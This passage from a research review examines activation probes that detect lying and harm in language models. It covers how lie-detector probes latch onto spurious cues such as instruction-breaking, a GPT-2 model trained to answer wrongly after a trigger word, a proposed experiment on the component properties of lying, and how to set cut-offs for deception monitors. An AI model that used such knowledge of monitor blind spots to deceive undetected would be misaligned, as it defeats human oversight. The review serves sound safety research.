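By contrast, *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports perfect transfer. Nyoma trained probes on lies about geography, science or history in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and each probe scored 1.0 on the other two subjects. But every lie came from the same role-play prompt ("Let's play a fiction game"), while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that detected the prompt rather than the lie would also score 1.0. Nyoma acknowledges this and reports a stricter test of transfer between the role-play prompt and a bluffing game. Scores averaged 0.87 within a model family and 0.82 between families.

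These lower scores are better evidence that the probes detect something about lying. They are still well above chance, though they come from small models and two dozen facts. Prompt length also affects comparisons between model families. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to match the length of the lying ones, transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 dropped from 0.96 to almost zero.

*Rift* also tries to separate lying from being wrong. Nyoma trained one copy of GPT-2 to answer correctly except after a trigger word, and another to always give the wrong answers. The measure, residual rank, is the share of the activations that their eight strongest directions do not capture. It was 0.165 when the first model gave wrong answers and 0.077 for the second, although the answers were the same. Nyoma attributes the difference to a conflict with the model's knowledge. The trigger word could also explain the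 difference, because only the first model's prompts contained it and residual rank can rise with text length.

### Probes that track something else

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, set out to discover what eight earlier probes were tracking. They gave three models 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and asked yes-or-no questions on which the persona would be wrong. They also collected each model's correct answers as an ordinary assistant.

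In the simplest comparison, every false answer follows a persona instruction and every true one follows "You are a helpful assistant", so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. The researchers therefore also placed true and false answers after the same persona instruction.

They then built three tests in which a true answer goes with the opposite of what usually accompanies truth:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model finds the false answer more probable.
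- **Persona belief:** the persona privately believes something false, but nothing tells the model to say it.
- **Compliance:** the correct answer breaks a formatting rule and the wrong one follows it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives either "(13)" or "[11]".

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe's training data | Separate instructions | Same persona instruction | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
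|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Lies and truths after the same prompt (Cundy and Gleave) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Facts plus instructions to answer wrongly (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

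All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the compliance test, and the remaining probe scored below chance on two of the other four tests. The probes evidently scored answers that broke an instruction as more likely to be lies. This would explain the Boeing example, where the truthful answer went against the role.

The training data may have taught the probes to call true statements deceptive. In the Goldowsky-Dill design, as von Klinski and colleagues describe it, the facts are true. A true statement that comes after an instruction to be dishonest contradicts that instruction, but the probe still learns to call it deceptive.

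The new probe in the last row is trained on plain true and false statements, plus questions for which the prompt demands the wrong answer. The false answer to those questions is both compliant and likely, so the probe can't use either cue as a substitute for truth. Its perfect scores on the three cue tests are expected because the researchers designed its training data with those cues in mind. Its score of 0.98 on personas is more informative because its training data included no personas. Other cues probably remain, however. On the model Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three cue tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the same persona instruction.

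Von Klinski and colleagues count a model's answer as a lie when it plays a flat-earther, because the answer contradicts the one the model gives as an ordinary assistant. They choose this definition for safety reasons, since a false answer can mislead a user whatever role the model is playing. Natarajan and colleagues treat a flag on harmless role-play as a false alarm, so a probe that flagged the flat-earther would be right by the first standard and wrong by the second. The answer is false and contradicts the model's ordinary one, but there may be no intent to deceive. The disagreement is about which of these properties a lie needs, and better training data can't settle it.

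### Harmfulness and refusal

Research on harm began with how models respond to harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) traces refusal to one direction. Adding that direction to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests. But a model can refuse a harmless request or comply with a harmful one, so a direction for refusal needn't represent harm. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues argued in 2025 that models encode harm and refusal separately. *HARC* (2026) supports this with measurements of both directions, which diverge most in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

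Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) provide behavioural evidence in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*. They wrote matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests in 11 categories, such as a plan for growing illegal cannabis indoors and the same plan for tomatoes. They averaged the difference in a model's activations between the harmful and harmless requests to get a direction for each category and a general direction for all of them. They then removed from each category's direction the part it shared with the general direction, and added the remainder to the model's activations while it read harmless requests.

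For some categories, the remainder alone made models more likely to judge a harmless request harmful. The effect was strongest for hate and harassment and for adult content, and the ranking of categories was similar in all three models. In Qwen2.5-7B, a larger effect on judgements of harm did not always mean more refusals. The remainder for hate and harassment raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but led the model to refuse 1% of requests, while the remainder for illegal activity raised them by 5.1 points and led it to refuse 7.1%.

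The directions that Park and colleagues found may reflect refusal as well as harm, because they kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one. They reduced this problem by reading the activations at the end of the user's request, where Zhao and colleagues had located the model's representation of harmfulness.

A single direction can summarize many probes for harm, but it may not contain all the information that probes can use to detect harm. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 probes for narrow kinds of harm, from racial hatred to employment scams. The probes' weights were so similar that one direction accounted for at least 95% of their combined squared length in almost every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. But after the researchers erased each probe's direction, new probes also reached high accuracy.

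The similarity between the 55 probes may exaggerate how much the kinds of harm have in common. Each probe learned to separate ten harmful questions from ten safe prompts taken from a different dataset, Alpaca, so any difference in style between the datasets would appear in all 55 probes. The words that scored highest for "weapon" and "data theft" included "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "the". Average accuracy was 0.90 on held-out prompts from the same sources and 0.65 on new datasets. Park and colleagues' matched pairs are better evidence, and show both a shared component and parts specific to each category.

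The direction for harm also changes across a model's layers. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) compares directions for self-harm across the layers of four models. Neighbouring layers have similar directions, with cosines between 0.76 and 0.92, but the average cosine between the first and last thirds of a model is between 0.14 and 0.38. In the Gemma model, the signal seems to be spread over many directions even where a probe can read it well. Park and colleagues found that adding a direction at right angles to the general harm direction in one layer usually increased general harm in later layers, so directions that look unrelated in one layer may still work together.

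Labeling is a problem here, as it was for lying. Both teams used categories that include tax planning and political campaigning alongside child abuse and terrorism. A company might not want its assistant to handle these topics, but many of them harm nobody, so a probe trained on them learns a usage policy as well as a concept of harm.

There seems to be no published probe for consent, though some of the harm data involves it indirectly. One of Park and colleagues' pairs sets copying a coworker's private files without their knowledge against backing up one's own files. The two actions differ in whether the owner agreed, but they are labeled only for harm, so a probe trained on them can't show whether the model represents consent separately from harm.

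### Three explanations for poor transfer

Poor transfer could mean that "deception" is a cluster concept and the training and test sets contain different mixtures of its component properties. It could also mean that the probe learned a spurious cue, such as breaking an instruction. Or the word might cover several distinct concepts, each with its own direction.

Of the explanations for why probes fail to transfer, spurious cues have the best experimental support. Von Klinski and colleagues identified particular cues, reversed them and saw scores fall far below 0.5. If a probe failed only because a new kind of lie was a separate concept, unrelated to the probe's direction, it would score about 0.5, not 0.03. When the researchers changed the training data to break the link between those cues and truth, a probe trained on the new data transferred.

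The success of combined training is not evidence against several distinct concepts, because a single probe can detect two kinds of lie that have nothing in common. Suppose honest responses sit at (0, 0), factual lies at (0, 1) and sycophantic lies at (1, 0). A probe for factual lies, with weights (0, 1), gives sycophantic lies the same score as honest responses, so its AUROC on them is 0.5. A probe with weights (1, 1) gives every lie a score of 1 and every honest response a score of 0, so it detects both kinds perfectly. Ying and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that their general direction is a sum of narrow ones.

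A fairer test is to leave one kind of lie out of the training data and see whether the probe detects it. In work by Moustafa and colleagues and by Cooney and colleagues, mixed training sets that didn't cover the test data brought no improvement. That counts against a single general direction that can be found by adding variety to the training data. But the evidence also counts against completely separate concepts, since probes for the five ordinary kinds of truth transfer well to each other.

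If deception is a cluster concept, the directions for different kinds of deception would partly overlap. Luikham found cosines of 0.52 and 0.44 between the directions for spontaneous and instructed deception, where chance would give about 0.01. The cosine would be 0.5 if each kind had two component properties, one of them shared, and the properties' directions were equally long and at right angles. But a common cue of the right size would give the same cosine, so the match doesn't confirm the cluster view.

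A probe for a cluster concept can also score below chance. In the expectation-inverted set, a probe that tracks falsity ranks the cases in the opposite order from the labels. People count falsity when they judge lies, so it isn't a spurious cue in the way that square brackets are. To decide whether a probe has learned a spurious cue or a component of the concept, researchers have to know what belongs to the concept, and they can't learn that from the model's activations alone.

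The cluster explanation is the least tested of the three. Moving from instructed to sycophantic lies changes the speaker's motive, the prompt's wording and the listener's expectations together, so if a probe fails, nobody can tell which change caused the failure.

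## Looking for component properties instead of the label

Researchers could change one component property at a time to see which change makes a deception probe fail. They could also build the detector from the properties. Dowty uses properties such as volition and causation, not the label "agent", to determine a sentence's grammatical subject, so a researcher following him would train a probe for each property and none for "agent". For lying, that means separate probes for falsity, disbelief and intent to deceive. The pupil who accidentally told the truth would score low on falsity and high on the other two, and nobody would have to decide beforehand whether she lied.

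Researchers have mostly tried this on thematic roles, where they have thousands of property ratings to train on.

### Which role properties are easy to predict

Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, trained one linear regression per property on a multilingual version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model. Each regression took the activations for a verb and one of its participants as input, such as "saw" and "I" in "I saw a cat", and predicted the participant's rating for that property, from 1 to 5, in Reisinger and colleagues' newspaper data. The mean squared error ranged from 0.47 for sentience to 1.29 for physical existence, or typical errors of about 0.7 and 1.1 points on the scale. Agent properties weren't consistently easier to predict than patient properties.

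Each probe also learned how much to rely on each layer of the model. When reading the participant, several probes relied on the same layers as probes for grammatical relations such as "subject". Most of these probes were for Proto-Agent properties, and most of the properties go with subjects in Reisinger and colleagues' ratings. A probe for volition may therefore partly detect that a noun is the subject. Researchers could check this with passive sentences such as "The judge was killed by an assassin", where the assassin chose to act but the judge is the subject.

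Kuznetsov and Gurevych also trained probes for discrete roles, and the choice of labels affected which layers the probes relied on. When applied to the verb in English sentences, a probe for PropBank's numbered roles relied on the layers associated with grammar. Probes for VerbNet's and FrameNet's roles, applied to the same sentences, relied more on layers associated with word meaning.

Later work extended the approach to other models. Lebani and Lenci (2021) partly recovered the properties from embeddings that give each word the same list of numbers in every context. Proietti, Lebani and Lenci (2024), in *On the Proto-Role Properties Inferred by Transformer Language Models*, used four models whose activations depend on context and found that the larger ones weren't necessarily better. *Syntax and Semantics Meet in the "Middle"* (2023) instead treats agent and patient as opposite ends of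 one continuum. A single scale can't distinguish a participant with both agent and patient properties, like Mary in "The bang frightened Mary", from one with neither.

Systems built to predict the ratings as accurately as possible better show which properties are hard to predict. In *An Argument-Marker Model for Syntax-Agnostic Proto-Role Labeling*, Opitz and Frank (2019) combined 50 small networks whose input includes BERT's activations. The table gives F1 scores for yes-or-no predictions and correlations with the original ratings.

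| Property | F1, news | Correlation, news | Correlation, web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Awareness | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Volition | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Causing the event | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Change of state | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Being created | 0.52 | 0.67 | not rated |
| Being destroyed | 0.14 | 0.41 | not rated |

Sentience may be easy because the noun usually determines it. "Assassin" refers to something sentient and "antibody" doesn't, whatever the verb. Whether something changes state depends on the whole event. Falsity, disbelief and intent to deceive also depend on more than one word, so they may be more like change of state than like sentience.

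The results for "destroyed" show why researchers need more than one measure. Kuznetsov and Gurevych's probes had an error of only 0.61 on this property, the second lowest of the eleven. But news stories probably mention few participants that an event destroys, so a probe that always predicted a rating near 1 would also have a small error.

Yes-or-no scores also depend on how researchers convert the ratings. Most systems count a 4 or 5 as a yes. *Multi-Task Learning for Joint Semantic Role and Proto-Role Labeling* (Arora, Malireddi and colleagues, 2022) also counted a 3 in its rebuilt version of an earlier network. The network's F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.91 for change of state and fell from 0.57 to 0.32 for change of possession.

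Adding a property to the list needn't require many new ratings. Rudinger, Teichert and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Davidsonian Semantic Proto-role Labeling*, trained a network on 5% of the ratings for one property and all the ratings for the others. It predicted that property about as well as a network trained on half of that property's ratings alone. But a network that also trains on the other properties' ratings may learn to guess one property from another, which would make it less accurate when the properties conflict.

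For larger models, the evidence comes from answers to prompts, not from activations. Spaulding, Ahmed and Martin (2025), in *On the Role of Semantic Proto-roles in Semantic Analysis*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for the properties and PropBank role of each participant. It gave the agent-like role to 90% of the participants it judged to have caused the event, 78% of those it judged to have acted by choice and 63% of those it judged sentient. This fits Dowty's view that causation probably matters most for subjects. However, the model gave the properties and the role in the same reply, so it may have made one answer fit the other. Including properties in the prompt often made GPT-4o's role labels less accurate, so there is little sign that it works out roles from properties when asked.

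### Evidence for the labels themselves

A model could represent "agent" itself as well as its component properties. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four small models on Wikipedia and plotted their activations by role. Agents formed a partly separate group, while most other roles overlapped. This resembles White, Rawlins and Van Durme's finding that human ratings contain one clear agent profile but several patient profiles. But roles that overlap in these two-dimensional plots may still be separate in the full activations. Some of the plots showed only the two directions with the most variation, which accounted for between 7% and 19% of the total. The others used t-SNE, which compresses all the dimensions into two and can distort distances.

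Griffiths and Musolesi also switched off neurons (single units inside the network) that seemed to respond to agents. This lowered the score for finding agents by 9.4 points in the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, but by only 0.8 points in a version with 355 million. They found the same trend in another family of models. Switching off random neurons made almost no difference. Larger models may spread the information over more neurons, though even the largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, is tiny by current standards.

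*Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, by Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, reports a more concentrated pattern, with 28 components accounting for 89–92% of the measured effect of semantic roles. Models of different sizes shared only 24–51% of these components, so a circuit for "agent" in one model may not be a good guide to the circuit in a larger model.

Who did what to whom has less influence on a model's overall activations than on people's sense of what a sentence means. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared "The lawyer saved the author" with "The author saved the lawyer", which swaps the roles, and "The author was saved by the lawyer", which keeps them. In all four models they tested, the original sentence's activations were closer to those of the sentence with swapped roles. People rated the sentence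 with the same roles as more similar to the original.

Denning and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to tell whether two sentences had the same agent and patient, and accuracy was mostly below 60%. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because each classifier received only the difference between the two sentences' activations. Suppose a model has a direction with a value of +1 when the man gives the woman something and −1 when she gives it to him. The difference is 0 for two sentences with the same roles, and +2 or −2 for two with opposite roles. No single cut-off separates 0 from both +2 and −2, so the test could miss a role that the model encodes perfectly along one direction.

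BERT's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, gave better results. The best head allowed 79% accuracy, and it linked verbs more strongly to agents than to patients in most kinds of sentence. Probes for lying have a similar problem, because a probe for disbelief has to detect that the speaker thinks the statement is false, not just that somebody in the story does.

### Building the label from named properties

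In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts a set of named properties and then predicts the label from those predictions alone. It might estimate a bird's wing colour and beak shape from a photograph, then use these estimates to name the species. If a user sees that the wing colour is wrong, they can correct it and the network will update its answer. A concept bottleneck model for lying would predict whether a statement is false, whether the speaker disbelieves it and whether they intend to deceive, then combine these predictions to classify the statement.

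These models have a known weakness called leakage, in which the property scores carry other information. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated it in 2021 with handwritten digits. Their network had two properties, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and had to classify digits other than 4 and 5 as odd or even. Neither property is true of any of these digits, so the network's accuracy should have been no better than chance, but it was much higher. A 7 and an 8 are both clearly not 4s, but their scores for "is a 4" can differ slightly, and the second stage can learn from the difference.

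In a lie detector, a disbelief score could be 0.97 instead of 0.90 only because the text is about money. If people in the training data judged lies about money more harshly, the second stage would learn to use that difference. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes most of this information, but it also removes real differences of degree, such as when a speaker is only 60% sure. For graded concepts, it is better to train the property probes first, freeze them, and then fit only one weight per property. This limits leakage but doesn't rule it out, because the probes may respond to the topic.

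### A proposed experiment

There seems to be no published experiment testing whether a model represents "lie" separately from its three component properties. A proposal for one follows.

The first step is to write sets of stories that cross the three properties. Each set has two versions of each property and one statement, such as Nora telling her brother that the corner shop is closed.

| Property | Present | Absent |
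|---|---|---|
| False | The shop is open. | The shop is closed. |
| Believed false | Nora thinks it is open. | Nora thinks it is closed. |
| Meant to deceive | She wants him to think he can't buy milk tonight, though she knows the garage sells it. | She is teasing him and expects him to realise it. |

Choosing one version from each row gives eight stories, which combine the properties in the same ways as Coleman and Kay's but differ less in other respects. Two hundred such sets would give 1,600 stories. In half of the sets, the speaker should say the opposite (here, that the shop is open), so that a probe can't use the word "open" as a sign of falsity.

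**2. Two groups of people judge the stories.** One group rates how much each statement is a lie. The other says whether each property is present, to check that the stories work as intended.

**3. Train one probe per property.** Each probe should predict 0 or 1, not just fall on the right side of a cut-off, because the next step adds the predictions. A probe for falsity could score perfectly on ordinary data by detecting disbelief, but in these stories a perfect detector of disbelief has an AUROC of 0.5 for falsity. Researchers should also check that each probe works equally well for all four combinations of the other two properties, and on sets of stories it didn't see in training.

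**4. Fit the label as a weighted sum.** As with the human averages, the score is a starting value plus each property's value times its weight, but here the property values come from the probes. Researchers hold out each conflict case in turn, fit the starting value and three weights to the ratings for the other seven kinds of story, and predict the ratings for the held-out kind. They then compare these predictions with those of a probe trained directly on the ratings for the same seven kinds.

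The Indonesian averages show how demanding this test is. A formula fitted without the pupil's story predicts an average of 3.6 for that story, close to the actual 3.27. A formula fitted without the story of the boy and the shop predicts 6.5, while the actual average was 5.05. Fitting the formula to all eight stories halves the errors.

Researchers can also test for leakage at this stage. The properties don't vary within any one of the eight kinds of story, so if the probes' scores still predict which stories of that kind people rate as worse lies, the scores reflect something other than those properties.

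**5. Researchers erase the properties and look for the label.** For each number in the activations, they work out how much of it a weighted sum of the three properties predicts, and subtract that part. No linear probe can then recover any of the properties, or any weighted sum of them, from these activations. Removing only the three probes' directions wouldn't guarantee this, since Boxo and colleagues could keep finding new directions for deception after erasing the old ones. Researchers then train a new probe for the label on what is left.

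If the model represented only the three properties, the new probe should fail. If it had also computed a verdict, such as "at least two of the three", part of that verdict would remain. The weighted sum of the properties that best fits this verdict gives 0.25 for one property, 0.75 for two and 1.25 for three. Subtracting it from the verdict leaves +0.25 for stories with none or two of the properties, and −0.25 for stories with one or three. A new probe could therefore classify six of the eight kinds of story correctly, but it would get the plainest honest statement (none of the properties) and the plainest lie (all three) wrong. This pattern of errors would be hard to explain in any other way.

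**6. Researchers steer each property separately.** While the model reads a story, they add the direction for one property and ask whether Nora lied, whether her statement was true, what she believed and what she intended. The difference of means is a sensible direction to use because it usually steers better than a probe's weights, and in a balanced design the effects of the other two properties cancel out. As a control, they add a random direction of the same strength.

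The main outcomes would mean different things:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The sum predicts conflict cases as well as the direct probe, and the label disappears with the properties | "Lie" has no linear representation of its own, and is a summary like Dowty's Proto-Agent |
| The label survives, with errors on the plainest cases | The model has computed a verdict from the properties |
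| The label survives and tracks differences between sets of stories | The list lacks a property that affects people's ratings |
| One property's probe works only when the other two properties are present | The probe has found ordinary lies, not the property |
| Steering disbelief changes the answer about Nora's belief but not about whether she lied | The model represents her belief but doesn't use that direction to judge lies |
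| Steering one property changes the answers about all three | The model doesn't keep the properties apart, or the push was too strong |

A second version should make the model the speaker, because recognising Nora's lie isn't the same as telling one. Researchers could give a model a report that wrongly shows that sales fell, and a reason to mislead an investor. If the model says that sales rose, it means to deceive but tells the truth, like the pupil. The property probes trained on the stories should detect disbelief and intent here too. If they don't, they have probably learned how stories describe liars.

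### Objections

The properties are also graded. A statement can be partly false, and intent to deceive may itself combine wanting someone to believe something false, expecting them to believe it, and hiding the fact. Breaking up the label helps only if people agree more about the properties than about the whole. For role properties in web text, Spaulding and colleagues report an average Cohen's kappa of 0.75, so the ratings are usable but far from unanimous. The second step of the experiment would compare agreement about "lie" with agreement about its properties. If people disagree as much about intent as about "lie", a separate probe for intent gains little.

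Separating properties that usually occur together may also be a mistake. A model may not distinguish them if it rarely needs to, and a probe that works on artificial stories may fail on real conversations. The seriousness of this problem depends on the pair. Honest mistakes are common, so ordinary text has plenty of false statements that the speaker believes. In jokes, fiction and polite praise, people say things they don't believe without intending to deceive. Liars who happen to be right, like the pupil, are much rarer, so researchers should expect the most trouble with those cases. They should test their probes on real examples of each combination as well as invented ones.

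The list of properties may be wrong. The two main sets of role ratings use different lists, and neither matches Dowty's. Rudinger and colleagues point out that the annotators never had to say where a participant came from or ended up. For consent, a probe for "knowledge" would be too broad, because some facts affect people's judgements of consent much more than others. The erasure test can reveal a missing property only if that property varies across the stories. For example, it can't reveal that danger affects judgements of lying if no story puts anyone in danger.

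A more radical objection is that models may use concepts people have no word for. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. They found directions in its activations that corresponded to unfamiliar strategies, and chose chess positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in some of these positions and then did better on new ones. People can evidently learn some of these concepts, which a list of existing chess terms would have missed.

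Language models learn from human writing, so they are more likely than AlphaZero to represent what people mean by "true" or "believe". But predicting human words doesn't require dividing up the world the way people do. A model might track whether a listener is likely to check a statement, which would group many lies with much honest small talk. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that researchers will need to invent new words for concepts like this.

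Probes for falsity, disbelief and intent could all work well on such a model without capturing what causes it to deceive people. Steering would give some evidence of this. If steering along all three directions hardly changes how often the model deceives people, but steering along an unnamed SAE feature does change it, researchers would do better to study that feature than to improve the three probes.

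## Graded labels, disagreement and the choice of a cut-off

Some texts will have no clear label, whether researchers are training a probe for "lie" or for its component properties. Researchers usually drop these texts or give them the label most annotators chose, and either choice can make the probe look better in tests than it is.

### Dropping the difficult cases

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. GPT-4o scored the stakes of each text from 1 (very low) to 10, and the researchers removed texts that scored from 4 to 7 from both the training and test sets. Their main probe's average AUROC of 0.916 on six test sets was therefore measured only on clear cases.

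Researchers can reasonably leave borderline texts out of training, because wrong labels make a probe worse. Leaving them out of a test is harder to justify. Even when a test includes them, AUROC can hide a probe's errors on them. Suppose a test has 40 clearly harmful texts, 40 clearly harmless ones and 20 borderline ones, of which 10 are just harmful enough to count. A probe ranks all the clear cases correctly but scores every harmful borderline text below every harmless borderline one. Of the 2,500 pairs of a harmful and a harmless text, only 10 × 10 = 100 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.96 on the whole test, even though it is 0 on the borderline texts alone.

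People may still disagree about a text that GPT-4o scores as clear. McKenzie and colleagues rated about 20 of the remaining texts from each test set themselves. Pairs of raters agreed on "high" or "low" for 85% of medical reports, but for only 58% of a set of prompts written to elicit harmful behaviour, many of which depended on cultural knowledge.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) filter their data differently in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. A language model works through a series of policy questions about each passage of a conversation and follows both branches when an answer is uncertain. The passage gets a label only if every path leads to the same verdict. Their probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, but that figure again excludes passages whose paths led to different verdicts.

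When a majority vote sets the label for a disputed text, the label doesn't show that annotators disagreed. The safety dataset *Aegis2.0* (2025) has at least three annotations per item, with about 74% agreement, and uses the majority vote as the label, so a 2–1 split can count the same as a unanimous verdict. Suppose 40% of people consistently find a certain kind of remark harmful. A vote among three randomly chosen annotators will label it harmless about 65% of the time, and a vote among a hundred will do so nearly every time. A probe trained on such votes will tend to learn the standard of the other 60%. AI annotators also disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared pairs of AI annotators on BeaverTails, another safety dataset, and found that they gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of items.

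### Soft labels

A soft label records the share of annotators who gave each answer. If six out of ten people call a statement a lie, its soft label is 0.6, while a majority vote would make it 1. Researchers can train on soft labels with the usual loss for logistic regression:

loss = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

Here q is the label and p is the classifier's probability. For a single text, the loss is smallest when p = q, so training pushes the probability towards 0.6 instead of 1.

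*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers trained on soft labels with classifiers trained on majority votes on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and classifying ambiguous images. Soft labels brought the predictions 32% closer to the spread of annotators' answers, as measured by KL divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs and didn't change significantly on the other tasks. The correlation between the classifiers' uncertainty and human disagreement also rose by 61% on average. On the sentence pairs, however, it was still only 0.28, up from 0.13, so the classifier remained poor at predicting which pairs people would dispute.

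Soft labels may help most with cases that majority votes tend to exclude from a category. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) covers arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Annotators disagreed most about the implicit ones, and majority votes tended to label these as non-arguments. A model trained on soft labels found 71% of them, compared with 61% for a model trained on majority-vote labels, although the two models also had different training objectives.

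Other results are more mixed. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates the benefit of soft labels from that of collecting new labels. In one comparison, new majority labels raised accuracy on undisputed items by 14 points, and soft labels added another 6. On disputed items, the gains were 1.3 and 4.6 points. A study that compares new soft labels with old majority labels can therefore overstate the benefit of soft labels. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), soft labels weighted by emotional intensity fitted the ratings better but didn't consistently improve yes-or-no decisions.

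The clearer benefit is calibration, which means that a classifier's probabilities match how often it is right. For example, in *WOLF* (2025), a test of deception in the party game Werewolf, a suspicion of 0.6 should be correct about 60% of the time. When people disagree about the answer, "correct" can mean matching the majority or matching a randomly chosen annotator.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that improving a classifier's calibration against majority labels can worsen its calibration against annotators' answers. They made an artificial dataset in which some items had a 70–30 split between two labels, so the majority label was always the same. They then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a classifier's scores by a constant. This cut the calibration error against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%.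 But it raised the error against annotators' answers from 6.26% to 9.64%, because it made the classifier more confident on items where it should have been 70% sure.

Compared with temperature scaling, calibrating to the full spread of answers cut the second kind of error by 55–87% on four benchmarks, two of which used simulated annotators. Using one randomly chosen answer per item worked about as well, because the random choices average out over many items. Researchers can therefore calibrate to annotators' answers without paying for dozens of ratings per text, as long as they don't replace the answers with a vote.

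### Keeping every rater's answer

Some safety datasets keep each rater's answer. *SimBench* (2025) describes one of them, DICES-990, as 990 conversations with a chatbot, rated by 173 people in the United States and India. Each question has about 72 answers on average, and raters can answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) uses a safety dataset with 123 ratings per item and an agreement score of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. In that dataset, raters' demographics were only weakly related to their answers.

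Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether AI replies were therapeutically appropriate. The paper attributes this to their different professional frameworks rather than to careless rating.

If a dataset keeps each annotator's answers, researchers can train a system to predict how each person would label a text. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) lists several designs, including a separate model for each annotator, a shared model with a separate output for each, and a shared model that also takes a learned list of numbers representing the annotator. According to the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026), the most successful designs share some of what they learn across annotators, which helps when each person has labelled only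 a few items.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict both the spread of annotators' answers (the soft label) and each annotator's own answer. The three best systems predicted individual answers first and built the soft labels from them. Some of the gains were small. For irony, the winning system got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label.

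These systems also work least well for the people whom a majority vote already overlooks. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and found larger errors for annotators who disagreed more with others. More ratings from a person didn't clearly improve the predictions for that person.

### What a soft label of one half leaves out

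A soft label of 0.5, like an average rating near the middle of the scale, can't distinguish a borderline case from one that people disagree about, because ten unsure people who guess and ten certain people who disagree can both split five to five.

Singh and colleagues argue that when people legitimately disagree, the spread of their answers is the correct target rather than a noisy estimate of it. That seems right if the aim is to predict what people will say. But some educated adults class 798 as odd, and it would still be fully even if people's answers gave it a soft label of 0.9 for "even".

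A rating scale preserves more information. In one item from the competition, four annotators rated how close in meaning "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" are, on a scale from −5 to 5. They answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average, 1.25, is not close to anyone's answer, but the separate ratings show the split. The "unsure" option in DICES-990 has a similar use. To find out whether the opinions are firm, researchers would still have to ask the same people again.

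### Costs, rarity and the cut-off

A monitor must either act on a text or leave it alone, so it has to turn a graded score into a yes or a no. Suppose p is the calibrated probability that an answer is deceptive, a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M. Flagging the answer has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of pM. Flagging is cheaper when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

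p > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, the cut-off is 0.1, and the monitor should flag many answers that are probably honest.

The probability has to be calibrated for the setting where the monitor runs. A probe trained on equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers might give an answer a 0.9 probability of being deceptive, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive in use, multiplying those odds by 1/999 gives about 1 to 111, a probability of less than 1%.

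The rarity of deception also affects what share of a monitor's flags are right. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of deceptive answers and flags 5% of honest ones. If 100 out of 100,000 answers are deceptive, it catches 90 of them but also flags 4,995 honest answers, so only 1.8% of its flags are right. For half the flags to be right, the monitor would have to flag only about 0.09% of honest answers while still catching 90% of deceptive ones.

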